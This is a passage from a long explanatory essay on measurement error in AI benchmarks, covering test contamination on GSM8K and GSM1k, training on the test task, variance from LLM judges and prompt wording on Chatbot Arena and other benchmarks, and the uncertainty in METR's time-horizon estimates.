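because memory only helps with problems that the model would have missed. Yi-6B-Chat scored 35.7% on GSM1k, so memorising 12% of GSM8K would account for its whole eight-point drop. The same 12% would add only 1.2 points to the score of a model that is right 90% of the time. The half-width for the difference between the two tests at that level is 2.3 points, so GSM1k could easily miss it. The results for the strongest models are good evidence that their scores were sound, and much weaker evidence that their training data was clean.

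### The shifts beside the intervals

The table compares the measured shifts with the original half-widths. For GSM8K, the half-widths come from the binomial formula and the test's 1,319 problems.

| Test and model | Original score | Half-width | New score | Drop | Drop ÷ half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.3 | 72.2% | 10.7 | 32 |
| ImageNet, average after Engstrom's correction | – | 0.4 | – | 3.6 | 9 |
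| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 0.2 | 95.5% | 2.9 | 12 |
| GSM8K, Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 2.0 | 75.4% | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K, Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 2.7 | 35.7% | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K, Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 2.2 | 75.5% | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 93.1% | 1.4 | 92.9% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

ImageNet's ratios are so much larger partly because it has many more items. Its corrected drop of 3.6 points is about the same as Mistral Medium's, but its half-width is less than a fifth as large.

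GSM8K's answer key also contains errors, and Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues produced a cleaned version called GSM8K-Platinum. Their paper *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) revised fifteen benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. The best models still failed some elementary word problems on the revised benchmarks, and label errors had previously hidden those failures.

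### Why pairing does not remove contamination

Wrong answer keys lower the scores of two models of similar ability by about the same amount, so their effect mostly cancels in a paired comparison. Contamination does not cancel in this way, because each developer collects different training data and the memorised share, c, varies from model to model. Even if two models had memorised the same 12% of a test, one with a true accuracy of 50% would gain 6.0 points and one with 90% would gain 1.2.

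Math-Shepherd beat Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 7.0 on GSM1k. This is an extreme pair out of 63 models, and practice on similar solutions may explain Math-Shepherd's drop better than memorised problems do. Whatever the cause, a paired bootstrap on GSM8K would centre on the 2.4-point lead.

Some developers now look for overlap between training tasks and test items before training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K. The comparison combines searches for identical passages and near-duplicates with a judgement of whether two tasks mean the same thing. This check of the new tasks is thorough, but it cannot rule out that the underlying model saw the test items earlier.

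The other approach is to keep writing new items. GSM1k's developers kept its problems private but promised to publish them by June 2025, after which new models could train on them too. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) presents its benchmark, ArxivRollBench, in dated editions, such as 2025a and 2026a, rather than as a single fixed test. An evaluator can also keep some tasks private and compare them with the public ones, as the research group METR does in its tests of AI agents.

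### Practising for the exam

New items can reveal that a model has memorised the old ones. They are much less useful for detecting that a model has practised the type of question, because that practice also helps on the new items. ArxivRollBench's developers treat memorisation and practice as separate causes of inflated scores.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of practice on MMLU and GSM8K. They took 56 base models, meaning models without later training as assistants, and split them at November 2023. Around then, developers began to report adding question-and-answer data to the main training run or choosing their data by its effect on benchmark scores. The group fitted

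A = α · max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, r is the score from guessing and c₀ is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then trained every model on the same extra material before the test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, too small to be significant.

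Two further experiments make it hard to attribute this to memorised test items. Giving only the older models some of this training recreated the gap, at 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and giving it to all the models removed the gap again. The researchers also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, a model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant advantage. When the prompt listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models had become better at multiple choice.

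Unequal practice also distorts comparisons between developers. Qwen 1.5, whose training data included instructions and answers, looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the computing power used to train it. After equal practice, the three families scored nearly the same for a given amount of computing power.

Whether unequal practice causes an error depends on what the score is meant to estimate. If a GSM8K score is meant to estimate how often a model solves school arithmetic problems without further training, a well-practised model is better at the task and its score is correct. If the score is meant to show which model has the better general foundation, unequal practice biases it by up to 19 points, and neither the item bootstrap nor a fresh set of problems will reveal the bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues favour the second use for base models, because people usually train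 them further before using them. That is reasonable for base models but less convincing for a finished assistant, which most people use without further training, although the group reports similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

### Are rankings safer than scores?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a co-author of that study, concludes from the image benchmarks that accuracy figures do not carry over from one data set to another, even when the two are similar, but that the order of the models usually does. Hardt therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. The argument appears in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay that introduces Hardt's 2025 book of the same name. The ImageNet rebuild and ImageNot both fit this view well.

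Model rankings also mostly held on GSM1k. For the 25 models that scored at least 75% on GSM8K, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.94, based on the published figures. Math-Shepherd fell the most, from 12th to 20th. A reader who chose from this list by GSM8K rank would usually have chosen well. The main risk was choosing a model whose training had targeted this kind of problem.

Hardt does not claim that the rule holds for language models in general. The ImageNet networks all trained on the same images, whereas language models differ in how much they have been trained on the kind of task being tested, so a weaker model can score higher because it had more of that training. Hardt's remedy, the equal extra training described above, requires the ability to train all the models being compared.

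The other difficulty is that many leaderboards now combine dozens of tasks into one ranking. Each task acts as a vote on the order of the models, so these rankings have some of the known problems of voting systems. Adding a few weak models to a popular leaderboard of this kind can change the order of the strongest ones, even though no model's answers have changed. By October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) had summed up Hardt's view of AI benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

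## Chatbot Arena data: one prompt wording and one judge for every answer

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, a visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The leaderboard therefore has no fixed questions for a model to memorise and no answer key that could contain errors. Each model has about 8,000 votes on average, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026).

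### From votes to ratings

The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. Arena picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps matter, and adding 50 points to every rating would change nothing.

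The published intervals show how much the ratings would move with a different sample of votes. Each match uses a new request in a visitor's own words, so the intervals include variation in wording and taste between matches. They don't include preferences that most voters share or the effect of how developers choose their entries. According to Messing, Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private variants of its Llama 4 model on Arena and published only the best score. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would still be about two standard errors above their shared true rating. Messing estimates this gain at 45 points from a sample with about 170 matches per model, but it would be closer to 7 points with 8,000 votes for each variant.

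Huang, Shen and colleagues, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the matches can change which model ranks first. They searched for the matches whose removal would change the ranking most, which is a harsher test than random resampling. A lead that so few matches can overturn should be well within sampling error anyway, so the ordinary confidence interval should already show that the lead is uncertain.

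### A model in place of the voter

Votes take time to collect, so several automated benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Arena-Hard takes 500 difficult requests from Arena users and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model. It uses the same instructions for every comparison, and its bootstrap resamples only the requests. Any bias in the judge is therefore the same in every comparison. General leniency would cancel out, because ratings depend only on the differences between models, but a bias toward long answers would help a wordy model every time.

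In an early run by Messing that compared the political leaning of pairs of answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer 91% of the time regardless of content, and GPT-4o did so 70% of the time. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring either model on average, but Haiku's votes are still mostly noise.

Judge models also declare fewer ties than people do. Human voters declared ties in a fifth to a third of Arena matches (the paper gives both figures), while the three judge models in Messing's main run did so in 4.4%. Four versions of the instructions, including one that copied Arena's own voting buttons, never raised the models' rate above 6%. Adding more judges that declare ties as rarely would not close the gap either.

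### Which errors shrink with more items

Messing splits the variance of a score by source, using a method from educational testing called generalizability theory. Suppose that M judges score N items under V wordings of the instructions, R times each. Leaving out two terms for temperature, the average score has variance

Var = σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/M + σ²_item×prompt/(NV) + σ²_item×judge/(NM) + σ²_prompt×judge/(VM) + σ²_cell/(NVM) + σ²_repeat/(NVMR).

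| Term | What it measures | Do more items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some items get higher scores than others | Yes |
| Prompt | One wording raises or lowers every score | No |
| Judge | One judge is stricter on everything | No |
| Item × prompt | A wording suits some items better | Yes |
| Item × judge | Judges disagree about particular items | Yes |
| Prompt × judge | A wording makes one judge stricter | No |
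| Cell | Other quirks of one item, wording and judge together | Yes |
| Repeat | The same call gives different scores | Yes |

With only one prompt wording and one judge, the three terms marked "No" remain at full size and can't be estimated. Messing therefore uses a crossed design, in which every judge scores every item under every wording.

One application uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Each of three judges labelled 141 model answers as safe or unsafe, eight times under every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and the corrected half-width for the average was 3.7 points. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance, their disagreements about particular items for 17%, and combinations of wording and judge for 12%, while wording alone accounted for almost none.

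Working back from these shares, one judge with one wording would leave a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, whatever the number of items. By contrast, the ordinary standard error with 12,000 items, the size of AILuminate's official test, would be 0.2 points. (AILuminate itself uses several evaluator models, which should reduce the problem.)

The 3.4 points depend heavily on the choice of judges, since three judges are very few for estimating a variance. In a follow-up with 24 items, Messing compared three groups of three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 1% of the variance in a mixed group, 4% among open-weight models and 41% among leading closed models. The strongest judges disagreed most, so mistakes by weak models can't explain the disagreement.

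### Coverage on 4,676 matches

Messing's Arena experiment used 4,676 matches between 55 models from Arena's public data. Three judges (GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1) rated each answer from 1 to 5 under five prompt wordings. The higher-rated answer won, and a difference below half a point counted as a tie. Averaged over the 15 combinations of judge and wording, the result matched the human vote 38.9% of the time. Messing treats this figure as the true value.

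The experiment then drew samples of 100 to 2,000 matches, 300 times at each size. A "naive" analyst picked one judge and one wording at random and computed the usual binomial interval. That interval contained the true value 93% of the time with 100 matches, but 79% of the time with 2,000. A second analyst used all 15 combinations of judge and wording and a model with separate terms for matches, wordings and judges. Those intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

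The drop in coverage fits the earlier theory well. At 2,000 matches, the binomial half-width is 2.1 points, and coverage of 79% implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 points between combinations. With that standard deviation, coverage should be 94% at 100 matches, close to what Messing found, and about 50% at 10,000. Messing also ran a simulation in which coverage dropped from 45% to 5%, but with prompt, judge and temperature effects enlarged to make each one visible.

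The corrected interval's success is less informative because the true value is the average over the study's own 15 combinations. The second analyst used all 15, so the only remaining error came from the draw of matches. That analyst also made 15 times as many calls. The experiment shows what goes wrong with one judge and one wording, but it doesn't show that the corrected interval would cover the average over judges outside the study.

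A harder test is to correct the interval around a score from a single combination of wording, judge and temperature. Messing did this for all 45 combinations in each application. MMLU has no judge, so each of its combinations included one of three tested models instead. The true value was the average over all combinations, except for MMLU, where it was each tested model's own average.

| Application | Coverage, naive interval | Coverage, corrected interval |
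|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 93% | 93% |
| Safety | 80% | 93% |
| Political leaning, rated 1 to 5 | 42% | 89% |
| Political leaning, chosen from pairs | 27% | 56% |

The result in the last row is poor partly because the judges had to choose between answers that barely differed. Another model that was allowed to call ties did so on 85% of the pairs. In this comparison, the naive standard errors were 40% to 60% smaller than the corrected ones. The paper's abstract gives 53% to 70% for safety and political leaning.

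### Spreading the budget

Since the formula predicts the variance of any design, Messing proposes running a small pilot to estimate the terms, then using the remaining calls where they reduce the total variance most. If the judge term is large, adding a second judge reduces the variance more than adding many items.

The MMLU test of this idea compared three ways to use the same number of calls on a pool of 200 questions. The first plan asked each question three times with the same wording. The second used one wording and asked as many different questions as possible, once each. The third, the guided plan, also began with new questions, because differences between questions made up 80% of the variance, and it used new wordings only when the questions ran out. The first plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times the guided plan's. At larger numbers of calls, the second plan ran out of questions, and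 its error was about twice the guided plan's.

That halving depends on the small pool. The full MMLU test has 14,042 questions, so an evaluator with the same budget could add many more questions before running out. The four wordings gave accuracies within 1.4 points of one another. Errors in MMLU's answer key lower a strong model's score by about as much, and averaging over wordings does not correct them. An earlier version of the analysis included a fifth wording, which Messing later dropped as faulty. Terms involving prompts made up about 30% of the variance in that version and 2.7% in the latest. It is worth checking that each wording works before averaging over them.

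On the safety benchmark, using fewer items and more judges reduced the standard error by only 9% at the same cost. Using three judges and three wordings for every item reduced it by 49%, at nine times the cost.

Messing also reports that averaging raised agreement with Arena's voters from 67.0% to 74.9%. These figures leave out matches that either the humans or the judges called a tie, and the averaged ratings produced more ties, so the two percentages describe different sets of matches. With ties included, agreement rose only from 40.5% to 41.6%.

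### How far wording moves a score

Small models can be far more sensitive to the prompt than the models in Messing's MMLU test. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two simple tasks, sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and judging whether a film-review sentence is positive (SST-2). They compared prompts that kept the instruction next to the question with one that put the instruction and list of labels before the text and the request for an answer after it.

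Moving the instruction lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of model and task, by 6 to 47 points. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 74.7% to 27.6% on AG News, which has four topics. With 500 items, the item bootstrap interval would extend about 3.8 points on either side of the higher score. On two reasoning tests, the same change shifted accuracy by −6.3 to +4.3 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that models treat a short text as something to continue when it is separated from its instruction, but they did not test this. Among the ten models they compared, which had 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, the larger ones did not reliably vary less between prompts.

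A prompt can also lead models to answer in a format that the scoring program fails to parse. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, a science test, measured accuracy fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their program looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, and the models often put it elsewhere. Changing only the program recovered most of the lost accuracy.

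Other work finds smaller but still important effects. Messing reports that Romanou and colleagues' *BrittleBench* (2026) changed prompts without changing their meaning, which lowered accuracy by up to 12% and changed model rankings in 63% of cases. For agents, Messing also counts the harness, the software that supplies the instructions and tools, as part of the prompt. By that definition, giving a model different tools also changes the prompt, and resampling the tasks cannot measure the effect.

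### Resampling items with all their wordings

An analyst who has tried several prompt wordings can use the cluster bootstrap, treating each item and all its wordings as one cluster. The interval then includes the item × prompt term, because a wording that suits only some items makes the item averages vary.

It still omits the effect of a wording on the whole test. Write the score on item i under wording v as

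s_iv = t_i + φ_v + c_iv,

where t_i is the item's score averaged over all possible wordings, φ_v is the wording's effect on every item, and c_iv is its extra effect on item i. Averaging over five wordings gives t_i + φ̄ + c̄_i. The same φ̄ appears in every item and every resample, so it cancels from the bootstrap spread just as the shared shift b did. If wordings vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, averaging five of them leaves an error of 1.3 points that more items won't reduce.

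Resampling the wordings as well as the items includes this error in the interval, though with five wordings the usual bootstrap gives only 80% of the correct variance for it. Messing did something similar for Arena ratings by drawing a new combination of judge and wording for each resample. The standard error of a model's rating was typically 1.5 times as large as when only the matches varied, and 3.5 times as large when the judges compared answers directly and the order of the answers also varied. The ranking was less affected. The judge-based ratings had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with human ratings, and averaging over judges and wordings made no significant difference.

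Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, note that a benchmark's makers usually write only one phrasing of each question. They treat the effect of that phrasing as systematic and assume that it averages zero across all natural phrasings of the question. If each item has its own independently written paraphrases, the cluster bootstrap includes their effects. But when one person or model writes them all in the same style, the effect of that style stays in every resample. Errors common to every version, such as a wrong answer key or the judges' tendency to avoid calling ties, also remain.

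### The case for holding the prompt and judge fixed

A company that always runs its assistant with the same instructions only needs to know how well it works with those instructions. For that purpose, the prompt is part of the system, and the prompt terms are zero by definition, just as the item term is zero when only the test's own questions matter. For a fixed panel of judges and prompts, Messing's intervals are too wide, with 99% to 100% coverage in simulations.

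Published scores are rarely taken to mean only accuracy with one exact template. People read an MMLU score as a measure of knowledge, even though the original benchmark, HELM and Hugging Face all use different templates, which can rank the same models differently. Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should state what they mean by capability before they measure it. An evaluator who means "accuracy with this exact template" can then say so and use the ordinary interval.

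Giving every model the same prompt is most useful for comparisons, because any effect the prompt has on all models equally cancels out. But models often react differently to the same prompt. When the instruction was beside the film review, Gemma 3 4B had the highest accuracy of the five models Karmakar and Chatterjee tested, at 92.3%. When the instruction was moved, it came fourth, at 48.8%. Every model got the same prompt in each comparison, but a paired bootstrap on either comparison would not show that the models rank differently in the other.

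The argument is weaker for judges. Customers use a company's assistant with the company's prompt, but they don't use the judge, which only stands in for their opinion. If the judge is treated as part of the target, the score measures which answers GPT-4 Turbo picks rather than which answers people prefer. MT-Bench, an older test graded by GPT-4, does not specify which version of GPT-4 to use, so its judge can change over time even though its name stays the same.

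## METR's time horizons: a bootstrap over task families

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, tests AI agents mostly on software tasks that a program can score, so it rarely needs AI judges. It converts each model's results into a length of time, called a time horizon, and publishes a confidence interval that accounts for some tasks being related. The intervals are far wider than those of most benchmarks, and METR's staff have estimated several errors that the intervals leave out.

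### From pass rates to hours

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models. That figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

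Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. They comprise 66 very short tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt either passes or fails.

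The formula linking the two appears in a METR analysis by Alexander Barry (2026), *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A model's chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

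t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, Barry's figures give a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so β is about 0.6. This makes the curve very flat, with predicted success of 91% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

### Redrawing families, tasks and attempts

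METR's tasks fall into about 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks. Its hierarchical bootstrap extends the cluster bootstrap to three levels:

1. Draw as many families as the suite contains, with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, redraw the tasks in the same way.
3. For each task drawn, redraw the model's attempts.
4. Fit h and β again to the new data.
5. Repeat many times and take the percentile interval for h.

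When fitting, METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families. METR recomputes these weights for every resample and runs the whole procedure separately for each model.

Redrawing only the attempts would miss most of the uncertainty. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. The expected figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and task length alone determined the chance of success. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

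### Why the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is so wide

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower end, or about three and a half doublings, which is about two years of progress at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months. Thomas Kwa (2026) writes in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

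A suite of over 200 tasks looks large, but few of them help to locate the horizon of a strong model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* traces the width to this shortage. Tasks that a model completes about half the time dominate the interval, and a model that strong passes nearly all the short ones. A simple approximation shows how much this matters. If the slope were known and each task were one independent trial, the standard error of ln h would be

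1 / (β × √Σp(1 − p)),

where the sum runs over the tasks. A task with a 50% chance of success adds 0.25 to the sum, while one with a 98% chance adds only 0.02. With 30 tasks at 50% and a β of 0.6, the standard error is 0.61, and the 95% interval extends by a factor of 3.3 in each direction.

That is close to what METR reports. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, an average factor of 3.5 each way. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours long to show where a very strong model starts to fail.

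Adding long tasks helps narrow the confidence interval. When METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon moved only from 289 to 320 minutes, but the upper end of its interval fell from about 21 hours to 12.

### What stays the same in every resample

Each resample contains different tasks, but every task keeps its recorded length, and METR fits the same type of curve each time. Barry's March 2026 analysis estimated how much the recorded lengths and the type of curve affect the results. Opus 4.6, then the strongest model METR had measured, was the most sensitive to these choices.

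| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons | Does the interval include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Mistake in the fitting program | Correction lowered recent models by up to 20% | No |
| Shape of the success curve | Alternatives lower recent models by up to 35% | No |
| Noise in human task times | Correction lowers Opus 4.6 by about 36%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible | No |
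| Public tasks | Dropping them lowers Opus 4.6 by 40%, most others by little | Partly |

The fitting mistake was a penalty on steep slopes, which METR removed on 3 March 2026. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data constrain its fitted curve best where its success rate is still high. From there, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. If a model completes 80% of 70-minute tasks, a slope of 0.60 gives a 50% horizon of 11.8 hours, and a slope of 0.55 gives 14.5 hours. The fit to every bootstrap resample used the same penalty, so the confidence intervals moved up with the estimates.

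The logistic curve causes a similar problem. It predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models sometimes fail them, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This improvement lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now be steeper. Across the eleven other ways of fitting that Barry tried, reasonable choices changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. A version with one slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

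Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time and fitted curves instead. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. For six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, their estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

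The 80% horizon is less well supported. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) argues that METR overstates it roughly tenfold because METR doesn't model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Most of Barry's alternatives raise the estimate, so even the direction of the error is in dispute.

### How well does anyone know a task's length?

METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of its tasks that have no successful human time it considers valid. The gap is worst among the longest tasks, with measured times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

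Barry estimated the noise in completion times using tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, so a four-hour task could easily take one person 90 minutes and another ten hours. Averaging several people's times reduces the noise. Expert estimates were slightly less accurate than a single timing, with 80% within a factor of 4. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

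METR also excludes failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Excluding them can make long tasks look shorter than they are. If most people give up after about ten hours, the successful times will be similar for a task that takes 1 to 10 hours and one that takes 1 to 100 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that counting the failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

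### Why noise lengthens the longest horizons

Random errors in task length make some tasks look too long and others too short. These errors roughly cancel for a model whose horizon is in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, but not for one whose horizon is near the top.

Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that truly take two hours, 30 that take four and 30 that take eight. In each group, the recorded length is correct for 10 tasks, half the true length for another 10 and double the true length for the other 10. Model A has a true horizon of four hours and completes 70% of the two-hour tasks, 50% of the four-hour tasks and 30% of the eight-hour tasks. Model B has a true horizon of eight hours and completes 84%, 70% and 50% of the same groups.

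| Recorded length | True lengths of these tasks | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 70% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 2 and 4 hours | 60% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 2, 4 and 8 hours | 50% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 4 and 8 hours | 40% | 60% |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 30% | 50% |

Model A's estimated horizon is still four hours. A fitted curve puts Model B's at about 15 hours, almost double the true value, because every task listed as 16 hours actually takes eight. The noise also flattens B's curve, which lowers its 80% horizon from 2.6 hours to 1.5.

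The example exaggerates the effect, since a real suite does not stop so abruptly. But the hierarchical bootstrap would not reveal the error in either case, because a task recorded at 16 hours keeps that length in every resample.

### Correcting for the noise by simulation

Barry could not remove the noise from the recorded lengths, but could add more and measure the effect. This method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". For each of several amounts of extra noise, Barry created 200 altered data sets, fitted the curve to each and compared the horizons with the original. The relationship was modelled as

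horizon with extra noise = observed horizon × e^(cλ),

where λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already present. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate for data with no noise at all.

For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain because it extrapolates to a noise level nobody has observed. When Barry doubled the noise, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed, as the example would suggest, since they were well below the length of the suite's longest tasks.

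A cruder check, which caps every task at eight hours, lowers recent models' horizons by a smaller amount, 10% to 15%, and some remain above eight hours. Barry takes this as a sign that the high figures are not due to long tasks with wildly overestimated lengths. That is reasonable, but the cap does not correct a two-hour task recorded as six hours, and such errors also raise the horizon.

ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%. If noise in those times has pushed the estimate upwards, a slightly wider interval around the same estimate corrects very little of the error.

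### The 34 public tasks

METR has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of its 228 tasks and asked people not to train on them. Dropping these tasks raises or lowers most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Barry doubts that this is contamination, although it looks like it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100%. In these tasks the model has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks of this kind.

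The last point is the most persuasive, because it explains the jump without relying on the developer's word. New RE-Bench problems, like the new arithmetic problems written to check GSM8K, would be a stronger test. Public information can also raise scores without contamination. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topic of every task is public and that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that held the time horizons of the best 2025 models. A developer could train for those topics without meaning to.

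To Barry, the 40% drop illustrates how much a few tasks can matter. The bootstrap only partly accounts for this. METR's labels suggest that each RE-Bench task is its own family. If so, fewer than 1% of resamples leave out all five tasks, so the interval mostly treats successes that reflect one shared strength as if they were independent.

### Inside the interval, but only just

METR's main defence is that its intervals are wide enough to allow for these problems. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the bootstrap already covers it. He also finds that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the estimates inside the original intervals. For Opus 4.6, the estimate is 7.6 hours with the noise correction and 7.2 hours with the private tasks, both above the original interval's lower end of 5.3 hours.

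The changes can add up, though. When Barry applied the noise correction to the private tasks alone, using four different curves, the estimates ranged from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, with two just below the interval. Each has its own sampling error, so an interval around any of them would extend well below five hours. Correcting most of the errors that Barry measured lowers the horizons, but counting failed human attempts would raise them.

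An error can also lower an interval's coverage without pushing the estimate outside the interval. If the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon is too high by the amount of the noise correction, and its logarithm is roughly normally distributed, METR's interval would have about 89% coverage instead of 95%. The loss is modest because the interval is so wide. If METR added enough tasks to narrow the interval to a factor of 1.5 each way but left the same bias in the lengths, coverage would fall to about 42%.

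### How much of this affects the trend?

Kwa argues that the long-run trend matters more than any one model's horizon. METR's original analysis found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error that multiplies all of them by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope. If every recorded task length were twice the true one, every horizon would also be twice its true value, but the doubling time would stay the same.

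Even some errors that grow with task length have little effect on the trend. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. If the recorded lengths were proportional to the true length raised to the power 1.1, the lengths of the longest tasks would be overestimated by a factor of 2.5 relative to the shortest, but the doubling time would be only 9% too short. Consistent with Kwa's argument, ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, although a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

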